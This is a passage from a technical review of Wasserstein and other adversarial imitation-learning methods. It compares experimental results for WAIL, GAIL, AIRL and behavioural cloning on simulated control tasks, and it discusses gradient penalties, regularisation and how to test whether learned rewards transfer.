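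### WAIL with one demonstration

Xiao and colleagues tested WAIL on nine simulated control tasks with known rewards. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. WAIL, GAIL and behavioural cloning all received the same data. Behavioural cloning fits the expert's actions by supervised learning and never tries them out in the environment. With a single demonstration, the average returns over 50 test episodes were:

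| Task | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | WAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain car | −98 | −107 | −100 | −119 |
| Acrobot | −69 | −84 | −71 | −79 |
| Hopper | 7,089 | 0 | 5,940 | 7,092 |
| Walker | 8,282 | 4 | 355 | 8,032 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,777 | 1,220 | −6,648 | 6,623 |
| Ant | 7,581 | 1,916 | 1,354 | 8,551 |
| Humanoid | 8,267 | 155 | 597 | 8,626 |
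| Reacher | −231 | −560 | −198,917 | −489 |

WAIL scores at least 79% on every task, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. GAIL scores slightly higher than WAIL on two of the easy tasks but much lower on most of the hard ones.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, WAIL's advantage over GAIL is mainly in learning from very few demonstrations. On the six harder tasks, WAIL beats GAIL in 11 of 12 comparisons with one or four demonstrations, but in only 15 of 22 with ten or more. Across all 46 combinations of task and data size, WAIL is ahead in 27, behind in 17 and tied in 2, so their description of it as dominant at almost every data size is too strong.

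The GAIL baseline also appears to have been weak. On the humanoid, its score falls from 9,293 with ten demonstrations to 2,580 with eighty, although more data should help. Ho and Ermon's own version matched the expert on a simulated humanoid with every number of demonstrations they tried. Xiao and colleagues report spreads over repeated test episodes, which don't show how much results vary between training runs. And because WAIL uses a penalty on pairs of samples, its success is little evidence about gradient penalties.

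### Wasserstein GAIL

Xu and colleagues used the standard two-sided gradient penalty at interpolated points, with λ = 10, and called the method Wasserstein GAIL. Each method in the table below used three expert trajectories of 1,000 steps and had three training runs. The table shows discounted returns at γ = 0.999, with standard deviations for the two main methods.

| Task | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Wasserstein GAIL | AIRL |
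|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4,097 | 537 | 3,339 ± 191 | 2,670 ± 437 | 3,303 |
| Hopper | 2,223 | 408 | 2,178 ± 44 | 1,184 ± 806 | 2,188 |
| Walker | 3,152 | 995 | 2,912 ± 335 | 1,565 ± 1,006 | 1,878 |

The Wasserstein method scores lower than GAIL on all three tasks, the reverse of WAIL's result. At γ = 0.99 it scores higher on the half-cheetah, 315 to 251, and lower on the other two. The size of the difference is uncertain with three runs and such large spreads, but there is no sign of a general advantage for the Wasserstein loss.

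The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. WAIL's advantage was largest when data were scarce, and three full trajectories contain 3,000 state-action pairs, compared with 50 in one of Xiao and colleagues' demonstrations.

Another possible cause is the way Xu and colleagues scaled the reward. In each round they subtracted the mean of the critic's outputs and divided by the range, because the raw rewards fluctuated and made training unstable. The reward therefore always has a range of 1, regardless of the critic's slope. As the policy approaches the expert, the scaling stretches ever smaller differences between critic values to that same range, including differences that are only noise. Subtracting the mean also gives an average step a reward of zero, so the agent gains little by prolonging an episode. That could hurt the hopper and the walker, whose episodes end when they fall,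 but subtracting the mean can't explain the lower score on the half-cheetah, whose episodes have a fixed length.

Return is also an imperfect measure of imitation. At γ = 0.9, Wasserstein GAIL scored 9.64 on the walker, while the expert scored 5.31. A perfect copy would also have scored 5.31, so the policy's higher return shows that it imitated the expert poorly. Multiplying the difference of 4.33 by 1 − γ gives a difference of 0.43 in average reward per step. If the benchmark's reward is K-Lipschitz in the critic's inputs, the Wasserstein distance between policy and expert must be at least 0.43/K.

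### A bound that depends on the class of critics

Xu and colleagues also derived a bound on how far an imitator's return can fall short of the expert's. It applies to any class F of critics, including the 1-Lipschitz functions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's return − policy's return ≤ C/(1 − γ) · (A + E + ε)

The letters stand for these quantities:

- A is the smallest critic gap that any available policy could reach on the sampled data.
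- ε is the amount by which the trained policy misses that minimum.
- E is the estimation error, the most by which the gap on the full distributions may exceed the gap on the samples.
- C measures how easily the critics can express the true reward. If the true reward is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions in F, C is the smallest possible total of the absolute weights.

In the proof, the difference in return equals the true reward's gap between expert and policy, divided by 1 − γ. When the reward is written as a weighted sum of critics in F, its gap becomes a weighted sum of their gaps, each at most the largest gap in F.

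For m samples from each side and critics with values between −B and B, the estimation error is

E = 2R_expert + 2R_policy + 12B √( log(2/δ)/m )

R is the Rademacher complexity of F on each set of samples. It measures how closely the best function in F can match random signs, +1 or −1, assigned to the samples. A class that can fit random signs can also fit noise in the data.

A smaller class F has a smaller E, but it may need a larger C to express the true reward, or be unable to express it at all. If F contained only constants, the gap would be zero for every policy, however bad. Xu and colleagues credit the gradient penalty with keeping the class small by favouring 1-Lipschitz functions. In their tests of ordinary GAIL, moderate penalty weights did best, which fits this account. But making the discriminator shallower had no clear effect, although it should help according to the theory.

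The bound does not help in choosing the penalty target k. If F contains all k-Lipschitz functions, doubling k halves C, because each critic can express twice as much of the reward, but it also doubles A, E and ε, so the product stays the same. In practice k still matters because the policy's randomness depends on k/τ. The bound does not capture this effect because it has no entropy term.

The bound is also very loose. With 3,000 samples, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term of E alone is 0.42. At γ = 0.999 and C = 1, that allows a shortfall of about 420, when returns can only range from −1,000 to 1,000. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but successive steps of three trajectories are not. For the full class of 1-Lipschitz functions, the complexity terms shrink as slowly as the sampling error of the Wasserstein distance. With the half-cheetah's 23 inputs, halving them could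 take 2²³, or about eight million, times as much data, unless the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

The bound for adversarial imitation grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while Xu and colleagues' bound for behavioural cloning grows with its square, and they construct an example where cloning does that badly. At γ = 0.99 the two factors are 100 and 10,000. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake may reach states the expert never visited and make larger mistakes there. Matching occupancy measures penalises all of this drift away from the expert's states. GAIL shares this advantage with Wasserstein methods, and it concerns the policy's return. The true reward appears in the bound only as an unknown function that the critics must be able to express, so a small shortfall in return doesn't identify it.

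### Rewards for staying alive

Zhang and colleagues trained their policies with PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO. With the three always-positive rewards, which worked on every task, training converged within a million environment steps. The negative reward log σ(f), where f is the critic's output, did no better than the raw output, which had succeeded only on the half-cheetah. With another negative reward, −e^(−f), the policy imitated well on the half-cheetah from one trajectory but less well from more. Zhang and colleagues used a different random seed for each data size, so that last result could be due to chance.

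Positive rewards probably helped because they encourage the agent to survive, which is already much of the task for a hopper or a walker. The clearest measurement comes from experiments with classifiers. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* compared reward functions with and without an absorbing state. An episode that ends early continues in this state, which has its own learned reward, so falling over no longer just cuts off the reward. Without the absorbing state, the always-positive reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the others on tasks where episodes vary in length, but adding the state removed that advantage. The paper attributes much of the learning to the reward's bias rather than to imitation.

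A simple control for this bias in Zhang and colleagues' experiments would be to train an agent on a constant reward of +1. That agent would achieve its return without demonstrations, so only return above that level would be evidence that the critic learned something.

### Penalty on, penalty off

Blondé and colleagues made the strongest claim for the Lipschitz constraint. They trained off-policy agents on five simulated tasks, using ten demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Agents trained with a gradient penalty performed nearly as well as the expert, while those trained without one learned almost nothing except on the easiest task, a double pendulum.

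Other remedies worked less well. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably but still left the agents far below the expert. Once the gradient penalty was in place, label smoothing added hardly anything. Blondé and colleagues concluded that the penalty was both necessary and sufficient in their setting.

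On-policy agents, by contrast, reached peak performance without the penalty, and on the ant and the half-cheetah they did so sooner than with it. The penalty sped up learning on the hopper and the walker and gave the best result on the humanoid.

Blondé and colleagues attribute the contrast to bootstrapping, which passes peaks in the reward on to the Q network. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but doesn't separate bootstrapping from other possible causes. Their off-policy method could also be more fragile because its policy is deterministic, because it follows the gradient of Q, or because it trains its discriminator on data from a mixture of old policies. All three WAIL-type studies used on-policy training, where a classifier least needs a penalty. A Wasserstein critic needs its constraint in that setting mainly to give the game a finite solution.

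### Where to apply the penalty

Blondé and colleagues compared the usual gradient penalty on lines with penalties at noisy points around either the expert's samples or the policy's. All three placements closed much of the gap to the expert. The penalty on lines was the most stable and gave the highest returns on every task except the easiest. With the other two, performance on the walker and the half-cheetah became erratic after peaking.

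Blondé and colleagues explain this by noting that a reward that changes smoothly between policy and expert guides the agent toward the expert gradually. Only penalizing gradients along the lines between policy and expert samples keeps the penalty in that region as the agent improves.

The explanation is plausible, but the test put the two noisy penalties at a disadvantage. The noise had a variance of 10 in each of the half-cheetah's 23 inputs, which gives it a typical length of √230, or about 15, so few penalised points were near the sample they started from. This also explains why the two penalties performed almost identically, although one was centred on the expert and the other on the policy. Smaller noise, or noise that shrinks during training, would test more fairly whether smoothing around demonstrations is enough.

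The lines have a further justification for a Wasserstein critic, because an optimal critic has slope 1 along the paths of the transport plan. A classifier doesn't have this property, so its success with this penalty can't come from computing a distance more accurately.

### Half a million agents

Google researchers suspected that many such findings depend on settings that earlier studies had held fixed. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, they trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varied over 50 design choices at random. The tasks included the usual walking robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that opens doors, hammers nails and turns a pen. For each option, they looked at the 95th percentile of scores, which is roughly what a user would get from the best of 13 random configurations. The score averages performance over all of training, so it favours agents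 that learn quickly.

Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay did about equally well, and only slightly worse than spectral normalisation. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Neither uses the slope of the discriminator. Agents achieved excellent results without any regulariser on the half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant, the four tasks on which Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty indispensable.

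The discriminator's learning rate seems to explain most of the contradiction. Without a regulariser, the best rate was 0.000001, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. A discriminator that learns so slowly has little chance to overfit before the policy changes. Agents with a gradient penalty or spectral normalisution were much less sensitive to this setting. A penalty may thus be very valuable when tuning the learning rate is impractical, and unnecessary otherwise.

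Regularisation did help on harder tasks, especially the humanoid and the hand, and in learning from human demonstrations. Most imitation experiments, including all the Wasserstein results above, use demonstrations from a trained agent. Human demonstrators pause, vary their speed and sometimes stop before the task is complete, and the discriminator can easily detect these quirks. On the two tasks with human data, the best regulariser was a loss that treats the policy's data as unlabelled instead of as wrong, which outperformed both spectral normalisation and gradient penalties. Blondé and colleagues had found that the same loss prevented their agents from matching the expert on any task, so the rankings depend on the data and the other settings.

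Normalising the inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward function or learning algorithm, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the task. This would be expected if the discriminator's slope matters, since normalisation changes the slope's units.

Blondé and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper that the methods that enforce Lipschitz continuity directly were always among the best, and they argued that the others enforce it indirectly. Dropout at rate r multiplies the Lipschitz constant of each layer by 1 − r, and weight decay in the last layer limits how fast the output can change. They extended the argument to mixup, which trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy data with blended labels, and said that it can also match a gradient penalty.

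The reply is reasonable, but the network can offset the factor 1 − r by learning larger weights, so the factor alone doesn't show that a dropout network is smoother. Measuring gradient norms in such networks would test this. The reply also makes the original claim much weaker. If almost any regulariser counts as a Lipschitz constraint, the experiments support keeping the discriminator from overfitting, but no longer favour a gradient norm of 1 in particular. In the Google study, a target norm of 1 was only slightly better than 0 on most tasks, and 0 was significantly better on the hammering task with human demonstrations.

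### What a reward surface can show

None of these scores measures the learned reward. Xiao and colleagues plot it for the humanoid, but only over a plane spanned by the two directions in which the expert's states and actions vary most.

The plot fixes the other 391 directions at their average values, so many of the plotted points may be combinations of posture, speed and action that the humanoid can't produce. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a large part of the plane may lie outside the expert's data, and they consider it an advantage of WAIL that the reward is still well defined there. But any network returns a number for any input, and a smooth reward surface has no effect on behaviour in a region the humanoid can't reach.

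Rescaling each surface to run from 0 to 1 also affects the comparison. GAIL's reward is a logarithm and can become very large in places. If it is 10 in one corner of the plane and between 0 and 0.5 everywhere else, the rescaled plot looks flat outside that corner, although an agent could still learn from differences of 0.5. The plots don't show whether this happened.

WAIL's learned reward surface changes with the amount of expert data, which form two wings on the plane. With one demonstration, the reward is concentrated on one wing or the other, while with 80 or more it rises smoothly along both. The expert's true reward was the same throughout, so at least some of these surfaces must reflect which demonstrations were available, as one would expect from a critic that measures distance to the data.

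Even a perfect picture would leave the main question open, because potential shaping allows two surfaces that look quite different to be equally correct.

### Freezing the reward

A better test asks whether the reward can teach an agent that had no part in producing it. It could go as follows.

1. Stop adversarial training and save the critic, along with every number that turns its output into a reward.
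2. Train a new policy from scratch in the original environment on this fixed reward. Train others in the same way on the true reward and on a constant reward.
3. Change the dynamics, for example by disabling a leg, and train new policies again. Run the old imitating policy there too, without retraining it.
4. Repeat all of this with critics from several training runs, and from several late rounds of each run.

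The first step requires a choice that is easy to miss. Xu and colleagues rescaled the critic's output by the mean and range of each round's data, so their critic alone doesn't define a reward. Anyone who saves it must also choose which mean and range to keep.

In the second step, training on the true reward shows what the learning algorithm can achieve, and training on the constant reward shows what it achieves through survival alone. One can then report the learned reward's result as a share of the difference between them. A critic that only marks the last policy's errors should fail this test.

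The third step changes the dynamics to test whether the learned reward describes the task or only which actions worked in the old environment, as Fu and colleagues did in their maze and ant tests of AIRL. The test also needs the old policy as a comparison, because the learned reward is worth keeping only if a policy trained on it outperforms the old one under the new dynamics.

The last step matters particularly for Wasserstein critics because, near convergence, a fully trained critic can reverse which behavior it scores higher from one round to the next. A single saved copy may therefore do well or badly by chance. In small environments with known transitions, researchers can also compare the learned and true rewards directly, after removing the shaping term that accounts for most of the difference.

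Xiao et al., Zhang et al. and Xu et al. each evaluated policies that had trained together with their critics. Their results show that a Wasserstein critic can guide a policy during training, but not whether the final critic could train another policy.

Blondé and colleagues tested random expert distillation, which uses neither a Wasserstein critic nor adversarial training. It trains a network on the expert's data to recognise familiar state-action pairs, then fixes the reward before the policy starts to learn. On every task, the agents settled into mediocre behaviour that kept them alive until the time limit. Because the reward is fixed, it can't overfit to the changing policy, but it also doesn't change when an agent finds an easy way to collect it.

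Recent studies, including Yang and colleagues' 2026 tests of their latent Wasserstein method, still rely mostly on imitation scores. Researchers also use these scores to decide which penalties to keep. In Guo and colleagues' traffic simulations (2025), the scores were best with no penalty.

Choosing methods in this way can work against reward recovery. The Google researchers also tested the two changes that AIRL makes to the classifier. The shaping term, which is meant to separate the reward from its potential, made little difference to their scores. Including the policy's action probabilities, which allows AIRL to retain a reward after convergence, significantly lowered the scores, mainly because it worked badly with an off-policy algorithm. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* notes that these features were designed to make rewards transferable, not to speed up imitation,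 and its recommended configuration leaves both out.
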